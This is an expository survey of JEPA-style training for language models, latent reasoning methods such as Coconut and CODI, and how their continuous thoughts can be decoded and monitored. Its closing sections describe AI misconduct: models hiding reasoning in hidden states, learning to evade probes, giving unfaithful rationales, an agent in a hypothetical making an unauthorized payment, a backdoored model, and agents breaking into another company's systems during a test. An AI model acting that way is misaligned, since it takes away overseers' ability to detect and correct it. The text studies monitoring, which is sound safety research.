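*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) adds a JEPA term to the training of ordinary language models. None of its authors lists Meta as an affiliation, so it is not a FAIR paper. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

A JEPA needs two views of the same thing. In vision, these could be two photographs of a building taken at different times of day. For text, Huang and colleagues use pairs such as a description and the code that implements it. For example, one view might be the question "How many ferries leave before noon?" and the other the database query that counts them.

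Each training step runs the model twice. The first run is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model reads the description and learns to predict the code token by token. In the second run, the description and the code share one input, and the embedding of each is the last layer's hidden state at its final token. A mask stops either from attending to the other, because otherwise the code's embedding would already contain information from the description.

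The language model also serves as the predictor. The software adds k special tokens after the description, and the hidden state at the last of them is the prediction of the code's embedding. If k is 0, the description's own embedding is the prediction. The combined loss is

L = L(next token) + λ · [1 − cos(Pred(Enc(description)), Enc(code))]

where cos is cosine similarity and λ sets the weight of the second term. LLM-JEPA has no slow-moving copy of the encoder, so the next-token loss has to keep the embeddings informative. After training, the model generates text as usual, at no extra cost.

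### Gains in fine-tuning

The main tests involve regular expressions, which are patterns that software uses to search text. SYNTH contains computer-generated descriptions of such patterns, and TURK contains descriptions that people reworded. Spider tests database queries, NQ-Open tests factual questions, and the other two datasets are GSM8k and HellaSwag. Each figure is the average accuracy of five runs:

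| Dataset | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| SYNTH | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| SYNTH | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| SYNTH | Gemma 2 2B | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| SYNTH | OpenELM 1.1B | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| SYNTH | OLMo 2 1B | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| SYNTH | OLMo 2 7B | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| TURK | Llama 3.2 1B | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| GSM8k | Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4% | 36.4% |
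| GSM8k | Qwen3 1.7B | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Spider | Llama 3.2 1B | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| NQ-Open | Llama 3.2 1B | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.4% | 70.5% |

LLM-JEPA did better in every case, but the largest gains were in models that scored poorly with ordinary fine-tuning. The two OLMo models, which already scored 87%, gained half a point or less. The 8B Llama scored far below the 3B one because it often failed to end its expressions properly, and its LLM-JEPA result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation of 16.8 points). Some of the improvement on SYNTH therefore probably comes from getting the format exactly right, although Huang and colleagues report that the 8B model still improved when they ignored mistakes at the end of expressions.

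The comparison also favours LLM-JEPA somewhat. The researchers chose the learning rate that suited ordinary fine-tuning best, then tried up to 20 combinations of k and λ for their own method and reported the best result. The extra tuning can't explain a gain of 14 points, but it could account for part of the smallest gains.

In a separate set of runs on SYNTH, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 56.0% and fell to 51.5% as training continued, a sign of overfitting. Over the same period, LLM-JEPA's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.8%. The two methods had almost the same next-token loss, so the JEPA term seems to improve accuracy in a way that this loss doesn't measure.

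Huang and colleagues also tried the method in pretraining. They trained a Llama model from random weights on groups of paraphrases, using each paraphrase to predict the embedding of the next. They then fine-tuned it without the JEPA term to classify reviews. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 57.8% on film reviews with two possible labels, and from 26.5% to 27.2% on Yelp reviews with five. Guessing would give about 50% and 20%, so neither model had learned much, and the result is weak evidence about pretraining at a useful scale.

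The second run doubles training compute. To reduce this, the researchers skipped the JEPA term in a randomly chosen fraction α of the training batches, which lowers compute to 2 − α times that of ordinary fine-tuning. Skipping the term in three quarters of batches and quadrupling λ raised accuracy on SYNTH from 64.0% to 73.1% at equal compute.

### How much prediction is involved

The predictor contributes little. The 1B Llama scored 71.5% on SYNTH with one predictor token and 70.4% with none, when training only pulls the two embeddings together. Several other models did best with no predictor tokens (k = 0). Predicting the description from the code scored 65.7%, which also beat ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit seems to come mainly from giving a description and its code similar vectors, much as SONAR does for translations. In a world model, by contrast, the predictor is central because it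 works out how one situation leads to another.

Huang and colleagues give further evidence of this alignment. After LLM-JEPA training, a linear map from the description embeddings to the code embeddings had an error of about 4, compared with about 3,000 after ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that this near-linear relationship explains the gain in accuracy. It may, but the error would also shrink if training had made the vectors shorter or less varied.

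Using contrastive training to keep the embeddings apart lowered accuracy to 34.4%, well below ordinary fine-tuning, though the method worked well for Omnilingual SONAR. The researchers tested only one temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the loss separates similar vectors, so a different one might have worked better.

### Removing the need for pairs

The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) identifies LLM-JEPA's main limitation as its need for paired text, since most text doesn't come in pairs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a text equivalent of the cropping and recolouring used on images would allow JEPA training on any dataset.

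One solution is to mask the same text in two ways. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) does this for language models that learn by filling in masked tokens. The model receives the text with 20% of its tokens hidden and predicts the embedding that a slowly updated copy of itself produces with 70% hidden. This reverses the usual arrangement for images, where the target comes from the more complete view. Because the copy needs no gradients, a training step takes a third less computation than in LLM-JEPA, though a third more than in ordinary fine-tuning.

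Nam's headline result is a rise from 42.6% to 61.3% on GSM8k for LLaDA-8B, a masked language model, but the baseline was an unusually bad run of an unstable training setup. Averaged over three runs, the gains were between 1.8 and 3.0 points. Nam compared the method only with fine-tuning without a JEPA term, so the results don't show how it compares with LLM-JEPA.

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, dispensed with the second view altogether. They assume that the hidden states of a good piece of text lie roughly on a straight line, at least over short stretches. Training picks three positions s < r < t at random and adds a small penalty for bends:

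L(bend) = 1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ)

The penalty would be zero if the hidden states were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and about 0.29 if the third were (2, 1). The model computes all three states anyway, so the penalty adds almost no computation.

With this penalty, the researchers used a sixteenth of the training data to match the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on SYNTH. They describe this as a violation of the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its amount of training data. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence is the accuracy of fine-tuned models on one set of computer-generated descriptions. The method also retains little of a JEPA, since it has no separate views and no learned predictor.

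In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) kept the pairs but stored them in a memory so that the model could train on earlier pairs alongside current ones. They report higher accuracy than LLM-JEPA on regular expressions, GSM8k, Spider and NQ-Open.

### Whether embedding prediction works on text by itself

All these methods keep a loss on tokens. Dinh and Vo argue that this is necessary because embedding prediction alone doesn't suit text. In an image, a hidden patch of sky usually resembles the sky around it, so its possible embeddings lie close together and their average is a good prediction. In the sentence "The ferry leaves at ___", the missing word could be "noon", "six" or "dawn". An encoder that gives these words distinct embeddings has the midpoint problem, while one that merges them loses information that a language model needs.

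To test this, Dinh and Vo trained a text version of I-JEPA, which they call T-JEPA, with no token loss. On 100,000 sentences, training became unstable after about 9,000 steps, and the vectors for different inputs then converged on almost the same direction. They trained another T-JEPA on 3 million sentences and compared it with BERT, a standard model trained to predict masked words. T-JEPA did no better than guessing on either of two tests. It scored 50.0% on classifying film reviews, against 81.9% for BERT, and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 59.7% for BERT.

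Their results for BYOL, an older method that also predicts embeddings, support the explanation. BYOL scored 50.2% on film reviews when the researchers masked words, and 61.8% when they replaced words with plausible alternatives so that the model had less to guess.

The comparison with images is less convincing. Dinh and Vo measured how many directions the embeddings effectively use. Their image model's embeddings have 1,280 dimensions but used fewer than five directions, about as many as T-JEPA's used before it became unstable. The image model was more stable, but it hardly learned a rich representation either, probably because 100,000 images is a small dataset for a network of that size.

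An earlier Meta model also counts against a general claim that embedding prediction fails on text. In 2022, Alexei Baevski and colleagues trained data2vec to take masked input and predict the hidden states of a slowly updated copy of itself, rather than tokens. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* describes its results as competitive in language, vision and speech. Dinh and Vo mention data2vec as a precursor but didn't test it. Its text version shares most of T-JEPA's ingredients, so T-JEPA's failure may be partly due to how they trained it.

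They also cite the LLM-JEPA paper, in which Huang and colleagues removed the next-token loss and the model produced only empty outputs, scoring 0%. But the remaining loss doesn't reward writing code, so the model would probably have scored close to zero even with excellent embeddings.

SIGReg wouldn't solve the problem, according to Dinh and Vo. It forces embeddings to vary overall, but that variation has two parts:

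total variation = variation between contexts + variation among possible answers in the same context

Only the first part is predictable. An encoder could satisfy SIGReg with the second part alone, giving embeddings that are well spread out but impossible to predict. Dinh and Vo expect a T-JEPA with SIGReg to avoid collapse and still do much worse than BERT, but they haven't trained one.

The choice of views may matter more than either side of this argument suggests. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tested how closely text embeddings match the structure of image embeddings. A text JEPA with well-chosen views ranked the correct caption first for 24.6% of test images, compared with 13.3% for a JEPA with badly chosen views and 11.8% for a next-token model. A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million images, matched the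 structure of image embeddings more closely than language models with up to 72 billion parameters. But matching images to captions doesn't require a model to write, so these results are compatible with the claim that text generation needs a token loss.

### Comparing FAIR's models with the proposal

LeCun's proposal has two halves: learning to predict in an abstract space, and planning with the predictions. The language models each share some of the first half and almost none of the second:

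| System | What training rewards | The vectors | Models the effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's proposal | predicting the embedding of what comes next | learned, free to drop detail | yes |
| Large Concept Model | predicting the next sentence's vector | frozen, can be decoded into text | no |
| Coconut | predicting the remaining steps and the answer as text | hidden states with no target | no |
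| Byte Latent Transformer | predicting the next byte | patch vectors with no target | no |
| LLM-JEPA | predicting tokens and the embedding of a paired text | learned | no |

The Large Concept Model looks closest to JEPA because it predicts only embeddings. Barrault and colleagues note the resemblance, but say that JEPA puts more emphasis on learning the embedding space, while their model concentrates on accurate prediction in an existing one, SONAR. SONAR is trained to preserve a sentence's wording, so the vector for a sentence containing a booking reference has to represent the reference, even though no model could predict it. A JEPA encoder could drop the reference, but a decoder could then no longer recover the sentence. Planning would also require a way to score candidate sentences, which the Large Concept Model lacks.

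Hao and colleagues cite LeCun's paper when they argue that generating text one token at a time is poorly suited to problems that require planning. But Coconut's training applies no loss to its continuous thoughts, so the model isn't trained to predict future embeddings. When small Coconut models search a graph in parallel, they follow links in the prompt and don't compare how desirable different outcomes are.

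The Byte Latent Transformer is furthest from LeCun's proposal. It is trained to predict every byte of its text, including spelling and punctuation, and LeCun wants to avoid training on such surface detail. Searchformer comes closer to the planning half of the proposal because it searches for sequences of moves, but it predicts tokens instead of abstract states.

FAIR built an action-conditioned world model from video in 2025. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on internet videos, then trained a predictor on videos of a robot arm together with records of its movements. To pick up an object, the robot compares the predicted results of different movements with an image of the goal. None of the language models has an equivalent of this second training stage.

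### One programme or separate projects

There is a reasonable case for treating the work as one programme. The teams belonged to the same laboratory and shared the complaint that predicting tokens makes a model work at too low a level. Two of the papers cite LeCun's proposal as related or motivating work. *VL-JEPA* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, lists the Large Concept Model and Coconut among language models that "process or reason in latent space". The teams also had some members in common, including Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, who worked on Searchformer, Dualformer and Coconut.

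The case for separate projects is stronger. LeCun did not co-author the papers on the Large Concept Model, Coconut or the Byte Latent Transformer. The Large Concept Model grew out of Meta's work on translation, and Coconut grew out of research on reasoning and search. In the LLM-JEPA paper, LeCun and his co-authors write that existing language models with embedding-space objectives, including the Large Concept Model, "fall out of the JEPA scope". Weak results from the Large Concept Model are therefore not evidence against learned world models.

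### After the 2025 reorganisation

Meta reorganized its AI work in 2025 around large language models. In June it hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. Wang took charge of a new laboratory for frontier models, which technically made him LeCun's boss, according to The Decoder's article *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, based on a *Financial Times* interview with LeCun.

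In October, Axios reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them at FAIR. Yuandong Tian, a co-author of Searchformer, Dualformer, Coconut and the latent-token paper, wrote on X that he and members of his team were affected.

LeCun left around the end of the year. He said in the interview that staying had become "politically difficult", that Meta's new AI recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", and that he considers language models a dead end on the path to superintelligence. He also complained that product teams had passed over FAIR's newer ideas in favour of safe and proven ones. The Decoder doesn't report which ideas he meant. He was promoting a competing company by then.

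That company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is building on V-JEPA outside Meta, with models that learn from video and spatial data as well as text. Alex LeBrun is its chief executive and LeCun is its executive chair.

Some of the language projects also continued without him. Omnilingual SONAR, V-LCM and the faster versions of the Byte Latent Transformer appeared in 2026.

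## Reading the intermediate steps

All of these projects move some of a model's work into vectors, which people can't read directly. Researchers have several ways of decoding vectors into words, but the words may not fully show how the model reaches its answer. In one GSM8k problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Suppose one of the model's vectors decodes to "30", the number of minutes she spends on crosswords. The vector might also contain a guess at the total time, which the decoded text leaves out. Or the model might work out the total some other way, without using the 30.

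People can read a written chain of thought directly, but it can be incomplete, or the model may not use it. Some maze models, for example, write an invalid search and still reach the right route.

### What the Large Concept Model's sentences show

Barrault and colleagues expect the Large Concept Model's explicit hierarchy to make long outputs easier for people to read and to edit locally. SONAR can decode every vector the model predicts into a sentence in any language it supports, so a person can follow the text step by step.

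Decoded text is weaker evidence of the model's intermediate steps than it looks, because the decoder tends to write a plausible sentence even from a vector that doesn't correspond to one. Suppose the model predicts the midpoint between the vectors for "Boarding starts at eleven" and "All later sailings are cancelled". The decoder may well write one of those two sentences, and the reader then sees a definite statement even though the model predicted only an average.

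Barrault and colleagues' round-trip distance can detect this. On a set of five-sentence stories, as on C4, decoding and re-encoding raised Base-LCM's distance from 0.177 to 0.237 but barely changed Two-Tower's (0.233 to 0.231). On Wikipedia, Two-Tower's distance fell from 0.307 to 0.297, presumably because decoding removed some leftover noise.

The check can still miss a shift, because it measures both the original and the re-encoded vector against the true next sentence. If decoding moves a prediction to a different point at the same distance from the truth, the score stays the same. A more direct measure would be

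‖encode(decode(x̂)) − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the predicted vector. A user could compute this for any output, without knowing the true next sentence. Even a small value wouldn't guarantee that names and numbers are right, since SONAR often places sentences that differ in only one such detail close together. Numbers and identifiers are also among its most fragile material, and they are what a person checking a summary would most want to verify.

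The decoded sentence may also omit information held in the predicted vector. A SONAR vector has far more space than a sentence needs. Most of that space is probably unusable, but the model can feed the predicted vector straight back into its input, so anything the decoder leaves out can still affect later sentences. Re-encoding the decoded text and feeding back that vector instead would prevent this. The text would then determine everything the model carries from one sentence to the next, much as tokens do when an ordinary model's output goes into a fresh prompt.

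The computation within each sentence would remain opaque. A researcher could decode the model's estimate of the clean vector at each of the 40 denoising steps, but the early estimates average many possible sentences, so the decoded text would be least reliable while the content of the sentence is still undetermined.

### Putting a continuous thought through the output layer

Researchers can pass Coconut's thoughts through its output layer, even though Coconut has no decoder for them and assigns them no token probabilities. They call this vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. It probably works because Coconut starts from a pretrained model, which always passed its last hidden state to that layer.

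Hao and colleagues describe a GSM8k problem with the solution 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, solved by a model that uses one thought per written step. The highest-scoring tokens for the first thought include "180" and "9". Each is a correct intermediate value, 180 if the calculation starts with 3 × 60 and 9 if it starts with 3 × 3. Hao and colleagues conclude that the thought contains more than one possible solution. This is only one example, though, and it could equally show a model that is unsure which number comes next.

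In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Connor Dilgren and Sarah Wiegreffe of the University of Maryland test projection on a much larger scale. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and CODI, using six thoughts each. The exception was CODI with GPT-2 on GSM8k, for which they used a published model. They then searched for complete solutions in the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position. The search works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers used in each step appear before its result.

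Carmen's problem is one of their successes. In Coconut's GPT-2 version, the tokens at the first position include 3 and 10, and the top token at the second is 30. The tokens at the fourth position include 5 and 8, the top token at the fifth is 40, and the seventh has 70, the correct answer.

The search found the standard solution in 54% of the problems this model answered correctly. The figure rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the search could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models, the figure was 65 to 71% with the question's numbers and 8 to 17% without them. Those models seem to put intermediate results into their thoughts but not the numbers used to calculate them.

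The 93% figure is inflated because, in a one-step problem, a correct answer and the numbers in the question are enough for the search to succeed, whatever the thoughts contain. The baseline is also easy to beat. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random solutions from other problems and found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time, but a solution to another problem usually has a different answer, so it presumably fails at the first check. Random solutions with the same final answer would have been a better control.

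The recovered text is also incomplete. Operators such as "+" rarely appear in these projections, so the search ignored them. A person reading 30, 40 and 70 has to work out that the model may have added the first two.

### Checking a solution nobody knows in advance

The backward search needs a known solution, which a person trying to understand a wrong answer doesn't have. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a forward method, which treats the top whole number at each position as the result of a step, then searches for numbers and operators that could have produced it.

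To verify a step, they change one of its inputs in the question and run the model again. If the 30 in Carmen's problem comes from 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should change the 30 to 60. They try three such changes per step. Among the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, every step of the solution passed at least one attempt in 93%, at least two in 84%, and all three in 67%. The test covered 460 problems in which every number is different and fits in a single token.

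Verified solutions were up to 62 percentage points less common when this model answered wrongly, so failure to find one is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. But Coconut was less legible with the larger Llama 3.2 1B, where the share of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2. CODI's share changed by no more than 8 points.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the thoughts may be readable only because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. Projection might fail on a model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining.

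### Training a decoder alongside the model

Another approach is to train the thoughts to be readable. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second language model during training that tries to write out the k-th step of the solution from the k-th thought, zₖ:

L(step) = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

Here yₖ,ₜ is the t-th token of step k. The error passes back through the decoder into the thoughts, so the model learns to make each thought decodable. In the Carmen example, the first thought would have to contain enough information for the decoder to write "10 × 3 = 30", because the decoder doesn't see the question and can't work out the step from it. After training, the model runs without the decoder, but a researcher can still use the decoder to translate thoughts.

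The extra loss also made the model more accurate. With GPT-2, Coconut's score on GSM8k rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% GPT-2 scored when it wrote out its steps. CODI, which already learned from the hidden states of a model given the written solution, gained only 0.6 points.

The researchers designed the method after studying why Coconut's training can collapse when it uses more thoughts. With five thoughts, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. Projection showed that the failed model's thoughts had become nearly identical and contained mainly numbers, with almost no operators. Legible thoughts are useful here because accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed this. But missing operators aren't a reliable sign of failure, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators in models that worked.

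A trained decoder learns to write equations like those in the training data, so it will probably write a tidy equation even from a confused thought. Projection gives an untidy list (for one position in Carmen's problem, it includes "whereas" and "plus"), which can alert the reader to the confusion. The decoder's loss also rewards a thought for containing a readable step, whether or not the model uses that step later.

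### Probes, and an audit of thoughts

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property in a model's hidden states, such as whether its answer will be correct. It can find information that projection misses, because it isn't limited to directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens. But it detects only the property it was trained on and doesn't describe the reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues compared probes, projection and SIM-CoT's decoder as ways to detect that a model had relied on a hint, and found that a probe on the answer tokens was the most consistent. Those tokens come after the thoughts, so this result doesn't show that the thoughts are easy to read.

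Seddik and Fard use probes in their audit, which sets four requirements for a valid thought:

- Causality: the thought can replace the written reasoning without changing what the model writes next.
- Minimality: it keeps what the output needs and discards the rest of the input.
- Separability: thoughts that lead to different outputs are themselves distinguishable.
- Stability: the thought reflects the range of answers the model might give, and doesn't depend on how one of them happens to be worded.

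They test separability with a linear map from thoughts to embeddings of the model's outputs. A thought passes if the map places it closer to its own outputs than to those of another question. For causality, they compute

R = 1 − D(thought) / D(nothing)

where D is the average difference between the model's token probabilities with the written reasoning and its probabilities with the replacement. If removing the reasoning produces a difference of 2 and replacing it with thoughts produces 0.5, the thoughts recover R = 75% of its effect.

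CODI and SIM-CoT met every requirement except minimality. CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average vector of several written tokens, failed both minimality and causality. To test minimality, Seddik and Fard gave each model its own thoughts in two prompts, one asking for the answer and the other asking it to restate the question. The thoughts helped little with either, so simply asking a model what its thoughts mean would probably work badly.

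The audit deliberately leaves out interpretability, which Seddik and Fard call "a property of an observer". They argue that the best thought for producing an answer may be one that people can't understand. Their results give slight evidence of this tension. SIM-CoT, which trains every thought to be readable, and CODI both passed the audit, but SIM-CoT recovered less of the effect of written reasoning.

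### Why a recovered value may be unused

Even if the second position in Carmen's problem reliably shows 30, the model may not use it, because it can still attend to the question when it writes the answer and could calculate 70 from there. Changing the question wouldn't show whether the model uses the 30. With 6 crosswords, the thought should change to 60 and the answer to 100, but both depend on the question, so they would change together even if neither affected the other. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore call their evidence from the backward search "correlational rather than causal", and they make no causal claim for the forward method either.

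A better test would keep the question the same and replace the thought showing 30 with the corresponding thought from the 6-crossword version. A model that uses its thoughts should then answer 100.

Cruder interventions remove or damage the thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that CODI on Llama 3.2 1B still solved about 30% of GSM8k problems without any thoughts. They treat this as evidence that the model uses shortcuts. But in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, a Llama of the same size trained only to answer directly scored 30.1%, while CODI with its thoughts scored 56.0%. By that comparison, the thoughts account for nearly half of CODI's correct answers.

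Cui and colleagues also added noise about a hundred times as long as the thought vector. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k with Llama fell from about 34% to 20%, while doing the same to a written token just before the answer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. They apparently disturbed only one thought, so earlier, intact thoughts could account for some of the remaining 20%.

CoLaR depended on its thoughts much more. Without them, it scored close to zero on GSM8k and about chance on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues attribute this dependence to stricter training, but the audit found that CoLaR's thoughts were poor substitutes for written reasoning. These findings are compatible because a model can need its thoughts to answer even if they don't serve the same function as the text. It can also fail without them because it never learned to answer that way.

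A model can also use its thoughts without gaining much from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, with written steps or with thoughts. On GSM8k, GPT-2 scored 0.3 points lower with Coconut's thoughts than when answering directly, and Llama scored 0.9 points higher. With CODI's thoughts, GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher and Llama 2.4 points lower. The Coconut paper reported a much larger advantage, 17.6 points, but its direct-answer model never trained on written steps. Learning all three ways together may have taught Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models to do more of the calculation before answering.

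### The other systems

A person could in principle study all 1,024 latent tokens, but couldn't study every possible continuous vector. However, the decoder that turns the tokens into text also takes the problem as input, so the same token can produce different text in different problems. Many details in that text must come from the problem rather than the token, and it is unknown whether the language model relies on those details.

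The labels on CoCoMix's features describe a topic or a kind of word, not a step in an argument, and the rest of the hidden state has no labels. Still, the successful steering examples are direct evidence that the model uses some of the features.

Like the hidden states of any language model, a patch vector in the Byte Latent Transformer may contain information about more than the next few bytes. But the model still reasons in written text, so the use of patches doesn't make its steps easier or harder for a person to read.

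| System | Can a person get text from the intermediate state? | Is the text complete? | Does the model use what the text says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer, Dualformer | Yes, the model writes it | Not necessarily; Dualformer leaves parts out by design | Uncertain; similar models succeed after invalid searches |
| Large Concept Model | Yes, one sentence per vector | No; the decoder can hide errors | Only indirectly, unless the software encodes the text again |
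| Coconut | A list of likely tokens | No; mostly numbers | Partly on GSM8k, hardly at all on ProsQA |
| CODI with SIM-CoT's decoder | Yes, one step per thought | Unknown | The thoughts can largely replace written steps; use of the decoded text is untested |
| Latent tokens | Yes, with help from the problem | No; 10 bits per code | Unknown |
| CoCoMix | Labels for some features | No | Yes, in a few steering examples |
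| Soft tokens | A weighted list of tokens | Nearly, apart from the added noise | Mostly the top token, where one dominates |
| Byte Latent Transformer | The next few bytes | No, but it writes its reasoning as text | Yes, the bytes return as input |
| LLM-JEPA | Ordinary written text | As in any token model | As in any token model |

### How far to trust the text

There is a good case for building models whose vectors can be decoded, because researchers can check the decoded output. Even partial text has shown what went wrong in the collapsed Coconut models and helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A decoder that writes whole sentences or equations also makes inspection possible for people who couldn't interpret a table of token scores.

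A trained decoder's fluency comes from its own training, so it is weak evidence about the vector being decoded. A sentence from the Large Concept Model, for instance, reads just as fluently whether the vector was close to that of a real sentence or halfway between two. People may trust the text because it is fluent, which makes trained decoders riskier than projection in this respect, even though their output is easier to read.

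The Large Concept Model has an advantage in testing for this, because SONAR can turn text into vectors as well as vectors into text. A researcher could change "noon" to "six" in a decoded sentence, re-encode the sentence, replace the old vector with the new one and see whether the following sentences change to match. Coconut has no encoder that turns an edited step into a thought, so the researcher has to take the replacement from another run of the model.

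## Monitoring models that reason without text

Companies that run AI agents can use a chain-of-thought monitor to look for signs that an agent is about to do something harmful. The monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the agent's written reasoning and flags suspicious passages. Software can then block the action or pass it to a person. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this kind of monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts doesn't write that reasoning down, so the monitor can't read it.

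### Why hard tasks leave a written record

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for protecting written reasoning in their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper has about forty authors, most from AI companies and safety organizations, including one from Meta. They give two reasons to expect useful text. First, an ordinary transformer can carry out a long chain of dependent steps only by writing tokens (necessity). Second, models often write down what they are doing even when they don't have to (propensity), with phrases such as "Let's hack".

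Propensity is the weaker protection, since a future model might learn to leave its reasoning out of the text. Necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text. The incriminating part could stay in the hidden states, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

Coconut removes this necessity, and Korbak and colleagues cite it as an example of an architecture that might not have to write out any of its reasoning. They ask researchers to measure how much harder such designs are to monitor, and to study whether hybrids that keep part of the reasoning in text could remain partly monitorable.

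### Monitorability and faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is a weaker requirement, because an observer only has to be able to detect a particular property, such as whether the model is breaking a rule.

Suppose an agent booking a ferry ticket writes, "The payment page is slow, so I'll use the manager's saved card." If it had decided to use the card before it wrote anything, the stated reason is false and the text is unfaithful, but a monitor reading this text would still catch the unauthorized payment. Text can also be faithful but useless to a monitor, if the model records its reasoning in a shorthand that nobody can follow.

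*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring text on legibility and coverage, two aspects of monitorability. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Coconut has no text to score this way, but a monitor that reads something other than text might still work.

### Written and continuous reasoning compared

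Ferreira and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answers directly, one writes out its steps, and the other two use the continuous thoughts of CODI and SIM-CoT. They added a hint to each question, a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint.

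A correct hint lowered the published CODI model's accuracy on GSM8k by about 25 points, to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models to exploit hints, and each then scored above 90% when given a hint.

They measured the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of hint-reliance than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The text monitors here are language models fine-tuned for the task, and the probes read the hidden states at the answer. "New" datasets are ones on which the monitors had no training. (The figures for the familiar datasets come from subtracting the published change from the published score.)

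| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, text monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, text monitor on the answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, text monitor on projected thoughts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
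| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In maths, written steps help the monitor because they often contradict an answer the model took from a hint. In Carmen's puzzle problem, a model might write "10 × 3 = 30" and "30 + 8 = 38", then answer 70 because the user suggested it. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. Projecting CODI's thoughts into words recovered most of the benefit of written steps on familiar problems.

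Reasoning about everyday questions is looser, so a model can usually find plausible support for whatever the user suggested. Only 26% of hint-reliant answers to these questions failed to match the reasoning, compared with 7% of other answers. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with text from a random question, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in this setup, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. This is good evidence against the assumption that oversight becomes impossible when models stop reasoning in text. But on everyday questions the probe worked best on the model that doesn't reason at all, so the property they chose doesn't require a chain of reasoning. A harmful plan that takes many steps could be much harder to find in hidden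 states. The result also comes from one small model that the researchers trained to show the behaviour.

### Whether probes can replace reading

Readable written reasoning can still mislead a monitor. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, a patient's stated opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the influence was hard to detect because the written reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent. Monitors may learn more from hidden states. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ramjee in which probes on a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor detected misaligned reasoning although the output looked aligned.

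Training a probe takes labelled examples of its target, though. Ferreira and colleagues could label theirs because they ran every question with and without the hint, but developers can't label examples of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. They also need to validate a probe in each setting where it's used. SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53 on new everyday questions, about the level of guessing. And if developers train a model against a probe, the model may learn to evade it, which can also happen with text monitors.

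A person reading text can notice things they weren't looking for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Probes look like a useful addition to written reasoning, but for now they are a poor replacement for it in that kind of investigation.

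### Looped models

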